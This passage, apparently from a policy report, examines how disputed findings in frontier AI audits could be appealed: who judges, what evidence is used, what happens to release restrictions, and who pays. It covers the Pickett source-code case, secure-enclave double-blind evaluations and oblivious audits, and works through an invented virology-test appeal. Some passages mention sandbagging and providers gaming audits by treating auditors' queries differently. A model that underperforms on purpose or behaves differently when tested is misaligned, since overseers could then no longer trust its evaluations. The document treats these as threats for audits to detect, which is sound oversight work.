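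Brundage and colleagues cover audits of a developer's overall safety and security, and sketch a dispute procedure more briefly. At defined points, the company could correct errors in the draft, supply evidence the auditors had missed, and respond to preliminary conclusions before they became final. The auditors would document these replies and, where appropriate, include them in the final record with an explanation of how they dealt with each one.

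Fixing the points in advance limits the risk of repeated objections. In the invented case, the developer would have to raise its complaints about the seven answers, the marking guide and the word "coach" together, so it could not save one for the week of the release.

If the two sides still disagreed, they would escalate the dispute to something like arbitration, in which a neutral outsider hears both sides and decides. The process must not significantly delay or obstruct the audit. Brundage and colleagues also recommend arbitration for disputes over redactions, until a standard-setting body can rule on them. METR can currently only challenge Anthropic's redactions in public. Under this proposal, an arbitrator could rule on whether a removed passage fits the agreed categories.

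### Four questions for each design

Whether an appeal is fair depends largely on who picks the judge, what evidence the judge may use, what happens in the meantime, and who pays if the finding was wrong. The three designs differ on all four:

| | ISO certification | Comprehension audits | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the judge | The certifier, from people not involved in the case | Depends on whether a regulator, an accrediting body or the company runs the board | Not specified |
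| Evidence | Whatever the certifier needs to gather and verify | Mainly the record of the original meeting | Not specified, but the company's replies are on file |
| During the appeal | Not specified | Restrictions stay | The audit continues |
| Cost of a wrong finding | The certifier carries liability cover | Not addressed | Protection from lawsuits for careful auditors |

None of them gives outsiders a right to appeal a clean result. In a comprehension audit, only the staff concerned and their managers can appeal. The auditors can decide not to hold a meeting if they think the risk is low, and the board can check those decisions only by watching how often they skip meetings.

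### Who picks the judge

Certification bodies choose who hears appeals against their own decisions. BSI's *Certification Business Policy* gives a client 21 calendar days to appeal and assigns the appeal to BSI staff who are independent of the issue. NQA's *Appeals Process* defines an independent person as someone with no direct involvement in the client's audit or certification during the previous twelve months. Such a person can assess the facts without defending their own work, but they share an employer with the auditor and may not want to embarrass a colleague. They may also feel pressure to side with the appellant, who is a paying customer. The independence rules address past involvement and do little about either pressure.

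Bureau Veritas has an arrangement for one type of audit that goes further. Sedex, which runs a platform where companies share audits of working conditions at their suppliers, uses this process:

- At the end of the audit, the supplier can mark a finding as disputed and write down its reasons.
- A team that had no part in the audit collects comments from both sides and has 30 days to keep the finding, remove it or downgrade it to an observation.
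- If the supplier still disagrees, it can take the case to Sedex, which hears both sides and makes the final decision.

The last judge works for neither the auditor nor the supplier, which is possible because Sedex runs the scheme and both sides accept its rules. No comparable organization runs frontier AI audits. The closest proposal from Brundage and colleagues is an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. It could accredit auditors, fine them and have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. It would have the expertise to settle individual disputes, but it would need explicit authority to rule on a particular finding before a release, because that is a different job from inspecting auditors in general.

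The weakest arrangement would be for an internal review board to hear appeals from a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues allow this when a company runs the audits itself, and they acknowledge that managers may press internal auditors to approve a scheduled release. The same managers could press the board, so an appeal would give the company a second chance to clear itself. If the board upheld a failing result, that would be better evidence of the auditors' courage than of a fair process. Sending appeals to an outside regulator or accrediting body would avoid this problem, but neither exists yet for such audits.

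### What evidence the judge may use

The ISO rules make the certifier responsible for gathering and verifying the information it needs to judge the appeal, so a client doesn't have to prove its case alone. This works well for disputes over documents, such as whether the client had a procedure in force on a certain date. It can also favor the client over the auditor, because the client may present records that the auditor requested but never received. Whoever accepts those records on appeal should find out why the client didn't provide them earlier.

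Under Brundage and colleagues' procedure, an arbitrator would start with a written record of each objection and the auditor's answer to it. For the virology test, the record would show why the auditor kept the seven answers still in dispute, and the arbitrator could have a second virologist mark only those. This would take much less work than repeating the audit, but the virologist would have to see secret questions and dangerous answers, and a full retest would need a way to protect both.

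An arbitrator could also refuse to hear objections that the company did not raise during the review, unless new evidence had emerged. Without such a rule, the company could save its strongest argument for an arbitrator who knows less than the auditor.

### What happens while an appeal is pending

If an appeal lifted the restrictions, every team that failed a comprehension audit would have a reason to appeal, however weak its case, because it could release the system before the board decided. Keeping the restrictions during an appeal removes that incentive, but makes the company wait even when the finding is wrong.

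Whether to keep restrictions in place during an appeal depends partly on how often appeals are justified. Suppose two out of ten appealed failures are wrong. Keeping all ten restrictions delays two sound releases, while lifting them lets through eight pieces of work that nobody on the team adequately understands. Keeping them is better unless delaying a sound release does more than four times as much harm as releasing poorly understood work. If half the appealed failures were wrong, lifting the restrictions would be better whenever the delay did more harm than the release. A board should publish how often appeals succeed, because a high rate would be a reason to loosen the rule as well as to retrain the auditors.

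The team can also end the restrictions without the board by fixing the problem and having the auditors verify the fix. Engineers who understood their code all along could show this within days. They would still have a reason to appeal, because the original failure would stay on the unit's record. The proposal's clearest omission is a deadline for the board. A team can plan for a decision it expects in a week, but an open-ended hold puts pressure on a company to work around the system.

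The certification standard's rules on appeals do not settle whether a suspension takes effect at once or only after the appeal. A suspended certificate is temporarily invalid, usually for no more than six months, so a slow appeal could outlast a suspension that takes effect at once. If the suspension waits for the appeal, customers meanwhile rely on a certificate that the certifier has already decided to suspend.

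The audits that Brundage and colleagues describe don't automatically block a release, so the main question is what the public reads during arbitration. A report could appear on time with the company's objection beside the disputed finding, and the auditor could revise it if the arbitrator ruled for the company. Publishing a warning about a dangerous ability late would do more harm than a brief false alarm, but a minor finding about record-keeping could wait a few weeks for the ruling with little harm to the public.

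### Who pays for a wrong finding

The final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 requires a certifier to have insurance or an equivalent arrangement covering injury, property damage and financial loss, in proportion to its clients' revenue. This covers the certifier's own failures in its certification work, not harm from clients' AI products in general. A company with a valid legal claim could therefore expect the certifier to be able to pay, but the requirement does not entitle a company to compensation just for winning an appeal.

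Proportional cover for auditing AI developers could become very expensive. Large accounting and certification firms can spread the cost over many clients, but a small nonprofit evaluator with only a few very large clients cannot. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may avoid the highest-risk systems for this reason. A company might also sue over a good-faith finding that damaged its reputation or share price. Even a weak lawsuit could drain a small auditor's resources, so the threat alone might lead it to drop a true finding.

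Their answer is a targeted safe harbour, a legal protection for auditors who follow established best practices and handle sensitive information responsibly. An auditor who ignored those practices would remain liable, and courts could decide afterwards whether it had met the conditions. The developer would bear the losses from honest mistakes, and the auditor would be liable for careless ones. That seems reasonable, because a developer can usually withstand a delay much more easily than an auditor can pay a judgment. But it is fair only if the developer can also appeal and get an honest mistake corrected quickly.

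Bodkin and colleagues would protect employees from discipline over a failed audit, but they do not discuss who compensates the company for a mistaken hold. None of the three designs specifies who pays for the appeal itself. If the loser paid, a rich developer could appeal freely and a small auditor might concede to avoid the bill. An audit contract could instead require the developer to set aside money for a fixed number of appeals before the audit starts, with the judge paid the same amount whichever side wins.

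## Re-examining a disputed finding without disclosing secrets

An appeal requires someone to re-examine the evidence, but the developer will not hand over its model's weights or code, and the auditor will not reveal its test questions. Courts usually protect trade secrets by letting only a few named people see them and punishing anyone who leaks. In 2026, Google and several partner organisations tried running the test on a sealed computer, so that neither side saw the other's material.

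### State v. Pickett

In April 2017, two gunmen fired into a crowd in Jersey City, New Jersey, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police arrested Corey Pickett a few blocks away and found a revolver and a ski mask along the route he had taken. The DNA on the revolver was too poor for ordinary analysis, so prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, a private firm in Pittsburgh. Its program, TrueAllele, compares the probability that a given person contributed to a mixed sample with the probability that an unrelated person did. The program identified Pickett as a source of the DNA on the revolver and the mask.

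No New Jersey court had yet accepted TrueAllele, so the trial judge held a hearing on whether the science behind it was generally accepted. Mark Perlin, who co-founded Cybergenetics and designed the program, testified for two days. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for the source code so that its expert, Nathaniel Adams, could check whether the program correctly carried out the published method. Perlin answered that the code was a trade secret and that more than thirty validation studies had already shown the program worked.

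Cybergenetics offered an inspection on strict terms, which the Appellate Division of New Jersey's Superior Court, in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), describes in detail:

- The expert would view the code at a time and place of the company's choosing, under supervision and on video.
- The expert could bring no phone or tablet, could take notes only by hand, and had to give the notes to Cybergenetics.
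- A breach would trigger an automatic fine of $1 million, on top of liability for any other consequences.
- The expert could have no commercial, research or employment interest in competing software.

Adams objected that he could not run the code or email specialists in biology and statistics. TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code, and Perlin estimated that someone reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to read it all.

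The defence proposed a protective order instead, which is a court order that lets named people use secret material for one purpose, with penalties if they reveal it. The expert would work on an isolated computer with the necessary software and could copy relevant lines into a report that the court would keep sealed. Nobody with an interest in a competing product could see the code. Prosecutors agreed to replace the private contract with a court order, let the expert keep the notes, and offered a viewing at the prosecutor's office. But they still insisted on handwritten notes, supervision, $3 million of liability insurance, and the automatic $1 million penalty, even for negligence.

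The trial judge refused the defence's request in June 2020, and the appeal judges reversed that decision on February 3, 2021. They held that a defendant can see the code of such software, along with its testing records, bug reports and change logs, after showing a "particularized need". A judge weighing that need should consider four things:

1. whether there is a rational basis for ordering disclosure, including support from expert testimony
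2. how specific the request is
3. how the court can protect the company's intellectual property
4. anything else peculiar to the case

Pickett met the test. Adams had explained in 24 pages why he needed to run the code as well as read it, and the defence had listed the files it wanted. A protective order could safeguard the company. The judges noted that a model order from the federal court in northern California, which hears some of the world's most valuable patent cases, lets experts print parts of the source code and includes no financial penalty. The fourth consideration was that TrueAllele's output cannot be checked against a true value. A laboratory can check a breathalyser against a blood sample, but no measurement shows the right probability ratio for a DNA mixture.

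The appeal judges told the trial judge to order disclosure under a protective order and then finish the hearing. They left the details of the order to the trial judge and did not decide whether TrueAllele was reliable.

### Did the defence need to read the code?

The judges relied on earlier cases in which software had turned out to be faulty. In a New Jersey case, a review of a breathalyser's code had found significant errors. Reviewers of FST, New York City's own DNA program, found an undocumented step that dropped some of the data and tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt, and the city stopped using the program.

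A third example is STRmix, TrueAllele's competitor, but it is weaker evidence for the value of reading code. In one passage the judges credited independent analysts with finding its errors, but in another they accepted that testing had found them first. The program's maker, STRmix (2021), replied that laboratory analysts had noticed the fault in ordinary use, and that the corrections to 24 statements in Queensland were minor. Prosecutors asked the court to reconsider and, according to Cybergenetics, argued that testing had also exposed FST's problems.

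Eighteen other courts had refused to order access to TrueAllele's code. National Law Review reports that the federal Third Circuit also rejected a defendant's request for it, in a case where the prosecution cited 42 validation studies and a false positive rate of 0.005%. In Pickett's case, however, Perlin had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies of TrueAllele and advised on the seventh. None of the studies checked whether the code carried out the method correctly.

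Testing software and reading its code catch different mistakes. A test can expose a fault without anyone knowing its cause, but only on the samples the testers tried. Someone reading the code can find a rule that misfires on a rare kind of sample, but can also miss a bug that one test would have revealed. In an AI audit, running the questions again is testing, while examining the marking guide and the grading program is closer to reading the code.

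The judges also thought the reader should be an expert working for the defence, who would look for faults that the program's builders tend to miss because of shared blind spots. But an expert hired by one side may exaggerate what they find, so it helps if a neutral person decides the dispute after hearing each side's expert argue their case.

### Ruling on access requests

Auditors and developers argue about access before there is any finding to appeal. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors who can only query a model miss problems they could find with access to its inner workings and development records. It also proposes a way to rule on contested access requests. These rulings need a standard, and the four considerations from New Jersey fit AI audits well.

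If an auditor asked for all of a developer's training records and the developer refused, the request would probably fail the New Jersey test because it is too broad. The auditor could instead ask for the records of one stage of training and have an expert explain why the auditor can't otherwise tell whether that stage taught the model to hide an ability. The developer would then have to argue for safeguards, such as letting the auditor read the records on its premises. The person ruling on the request could also ask, under the fourth heading, whether more queries or computing power would answer the question just as well.

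An auditor can lose a request for disclosure under this test. In a 2020 case about software that compares bullets, the same New Jersey court set aside an order to disclose the algorithms because the defendant had not yet shown a concrete need for them.

The procedure in Pickett's case would be too slow for AI. Perlin finished his main testimony in April 2019, and the appeal judges settled the access dispute 22 months later. The lawyers had put off arguing the request at least seven times while they negotiated. By comparison, Anthropic had a stronger model by the end of METR's nine-week review of its February 2026 report. An audit plan would need to name the person who rules on access and give them only days to decide.

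### How a secure enclave proves what it ran

A protective order allows a few people to see the secret. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the auditor never receives the weights and the developer never sees the questions. The test uses a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the company running the computer can't read it.

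The enclave also has to prove which software it is running, a step called attestation. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign messages, and publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. As the enclave starts, it computes a hash of each layer of software and signs the list of hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.

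Before sending any data, each side checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprints match the software it expects. It also checks that the message includes a random number it has just supplied, so that nobody can replay an old message. To get the expected fingerprints, each side can rebuild the software from its published source code and compute them, or rely on someone else who has done so. The chip's own lowest-level software is closed, so everyone has to trust the manufacturer for that part.

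Attestation proves only which program is running. Each side still has to decide whether it trusts that program with its secrets.

### Approving code that nobody else can read

Trask and colleagues illustrate the idea with two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a published program that compares two numbers, reports which is larger and deletes both. After checking the enclave's fingerprints, each sends in their balance, and both learn only who is richer.

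This works because both millionaires can read the program. In an AI test, the developer's code for running the model and the auditor's grading code can both be trade secrets. But even secret code consists of elementary operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, which are not secret. The developer can hide how it arranges these operations if a checking program confirms that the hidden code uses only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data over a network. The auditor then knows that the hidden code can't send the questions out, without learning the model's design.

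OpenMined, the nonprofit that makes PySyft, the main software, built this into a procedure in which both sides upload their code and data to the enclave. Each side receives the other's code with the secret parts hidden, along with confirmation of what those parts can do. The enclave runs the test only after both sides approve it, and they can agree in advance that only one of them gets the results.

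The approved list protects secrets but doesn't guarantee a fair test, because hidden code that can only add and multiply could still make the model's answers worse. For an appeal, the auditor would also need to know that the developer was running the same model and code as in the original audit.

### The pilot with Google's model

In a 2024 trial described in OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute used PySyft with public stand-ins for the secret model and test. The stand-ins were GPT-2, released in 2019, and five rows of a public biology dataset.

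The first test with real secrets took place in the summer of 2026. AVERI, the AI auditing institute that Miles Brundage runs, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on questions from MLCommons, an industry group that makes AI benchmarks. The questions covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and nobody had put them to a model before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) state in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see their questions.

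AVERI graded the answers itself and gave Google a confidential report, according to MINT Research's *AVERI tested Gemini on prompts Google was never allowed to see*. Nobody published a safety score, so although the pilot demonstrated the method, the public learned nothing from it about how safe the model was.

The pilot also fell short of the design in several ways. Google could not rebuild the whole model from open-source components in time, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody had inspected or checked against the approved list. Outsiders could not fully rebuild the enclave's operating system. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

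An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't collude against them. In this pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the developer under test, so AVERI had to trust it more than the design intends. An auditor in a bitter dispute would want a cloud run by neither side. The developer might then worry about who controls the computers that hold its weights, although the encryption is meant to keep the cloud company out.

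Trask and colleagues cite an earlier Nvidia estimate that the method adds less than 5% in computing overhead. They found that most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review. The pilot used one graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, but the largest models need many chips working together, which Trask and colleagues plan to try next.

The same technology could help after an appeal. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype that lets users verify that the model they are talking to is the one that passed an audit. A developer that had fixed a fault could use such a system to show that customers were getting the repaired version.

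### Hiding which answers count

Developers can also cheat by treating the auditor's questions differently from everyone else's. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to look for fraudulent advertisements and removed the advertisements those searches would find. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a type of audit that hides which answers the auditor will check.

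The audit tests whether a system gives favourable decisions to two groups at similar rates. In an ordinary audit of 400 people, 200 in each group, a company whose gap is one percentage point above the limit needs to change only two answers to pass.

In an oblivious audit, the auditor and the company agree on a large pool of cases. The company answers all of them and commits to the answers with a cryptographic fingerprint, so it can't change them later. The auditor then secretly picks a sample and collects those answers through private information retrieval, a technique for fetching a record from a database without the database's owner learning which one. The company therefore can't tamper with only the sampled cases.

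Godinot and colleagues calculated the effect on data from the COMPAS dispute, using a pool of 2,778 people and a sample half that size. In an ordinary audit, a company would have to change 39 answers in the sample to hide half of its racial gap. In an oblivious audit, a company that wanted to be fairly sure of passing would have to change 156 answers in the pool, which would remove the gap entirely. If the auditor secretly knew the system's real answers for 50 people in the sample, it would catch the cheating 90% of the time, up from 68%.

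The improvement depends on the company being cautious. If it removed only half the gap across the whole pool, it would change 78 answers, the same share as in the ordinary audit (2.8%), so the auditor would be no more likely to catch it. But the company would then have a roughly even chance of failing the audit, because it wouldn't know which half of the pool the auditor would use. Small groups remain a problem. In a pool of social media posts where the smaller group made up 8%, the auditor would catch the cheating less than 3% of the time, even with 50 known answers.

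Fetching the answers takes about 28 milliseconds per query for a database of 128 megabytes and under four seconds for one of 8 gigabytes. The main drawback is that the company has to answer every case in the pool. It also sees every case, so the method suits tests whose questions are not secret. If the questions must be kept secret from the company too, it could run its model on encrypted questions, but that takes much more computing and often requires changes to the model.

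### Proving a result without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could publish a fingerprint of its model, answer the test and attach a proof that the fingerprinted model produced those answers. The auditor could check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting the chip maker. Researchers have also designed such proofs to show that a company trained a simple model fairly, or that its decisions about real customers met a fairness standard.

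The proofs can require a lot of extra computing, and Godinot and colleagues point out that the developer has to participate actively. The developer also has to see the questions, because it runs the model on them itself. A proof would therefore help an auditor who suspected that the developer had swapped the model, but it would not help a developer who wanted to challenge a secret test.

| Method | Who sees the secrets | Whom or what both sides trust | Main cost |
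|---|---|---|---|
| Protective order | A few named experts | The experts, and the judge's power to punish them | Time spent negotiating terms |
| Secure enclave | Neither side sees the other's | The chip maker, and usually the cloud company | Legal agreements and code review |
| Oblivious audit | The developer sees every question, but not which ones count | Cryptography | Answering a larger set of questions |
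| Zero-knowledge proof | The developer sees the questions, and the auditor doesn't see the model | Cryptography | Computing, and work by the developer |

### An appeal over the virology test

In the invented virology case, the model gave 33 correct answers, above the threshold of 30, but the developer still disputes seven of them as too vague. The marking guide is too dangerous to publish.

Before the audit, the developer and auditor gave fingerprints of the model, the code that runs it, the sixty questions and the marking guide to a neutral reviewer they had both accepted in the audit plan. The developer kept the model and the auditor kept the test. After the audit, they added a fingerprint of the model's original answers. During the appeal, the reviewer can use the fingerprints to check whether any of this material has changed, but can't work out its contents from them.

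The reviewer starts with the seven disputed answers. A virologist who has worked for neither side and has not seen the auditor's marks reads them in a secure room, alongside the relevant parts of the marking guide. The virologist can type notes on a computer that stays in the room and can consult a second approved expert, which avoids the problems that Adams had with Cybergenetics. The developer also names an expert to read the seven answers and argue its case. This expert must not help train the developer's models, so the auditor can keep using the other 53 questions, and probably these seven.

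The virologist agrees with the developer about three of the seven answers, and the score falls to 30. The finding still holds, but only by one answer, so a different run of the same model might have passed.

The reviewer therefore reruns the test in a secure enclave on a cloud that neither side owns. The reviewer sets up the enclave, because whoever does so could switch it off to stop a run that was going badly. The enclave loads the model and the questions, and both sides confirm the fingerprints and approve the code. Only the reviewer receives the model's answers, which are hazardous too. The virologist marks them by the same standard as the seven.

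The audit plan specified that the average of five runs would count. The scores are 31, 29, 32, 33 and 30, which average 31, so the finding stands again. If the plan had allowed a single rerun, the developer could have got the 29 and cleared its model. The finding is still narrow, because the average is only one answer above the threshold, well within the normal variation between runs.

The public ruling states that the finding stands, that the virologist rejected three of the seven disputed answers, and that five reruns averaged 31 against a threshold of 30. It adds that the other four answers were specific enough for an untrained reader to follow. It omits the questions, the answers, the marking guide and any details of the model's design. Nobody can learn laboratory steps from these numbers, but readers can see how close the result was. Publishing only "appeal dismissed" would have made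 the finding look stronger than it was.

### What a rerun can't settle

The five reruns show that the model's score is repeatable, but they don't show that the test measures the right thing. Only someone who read the marking guide could notice a wrong step in it, so an enclave that kept the guide secret from everyone would also hide the mistake. A developer that thinks the guide is wrong should ask for an expert to read it before asking for a rerun.

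The developer also objected that answering written questions is very different from coaching someone at a lab bench. A rerun can't settle this, so the two sides would need evidence from people trying to follow the model's advice, or the judgement of experts who have taught beginners. The same difficulty arose with TrueAllele. There was no true value to compare its output with, so a second run could show only that the program was consistent.

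A rerun can also repeat the effects of sandbagging or memorised questions. In a dispute over memorisation, the auditor would need fresh questions, like the reserve that MLCommons kept for the pilot. The reviewer could test the model on both sets in the same enclave. If the model did much worse on the fresh questions, the old score was probably too high.

Disputes over judgement therefore still need a trusted reader, and two good virologists might disagree about whether an answer is too vague. The audit plan could have three virologists mark the answer separately and decide by majority. But each added reader is one more person who knows the test's dangerous answers.

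The public can't check the virologist's reading, but the reviewer can publish the fingerprints with the ruling and order both sides to keep the sealed material. A court or regulator that later re-examines the finding can then confirm that it has the same model, questions and marking guide.
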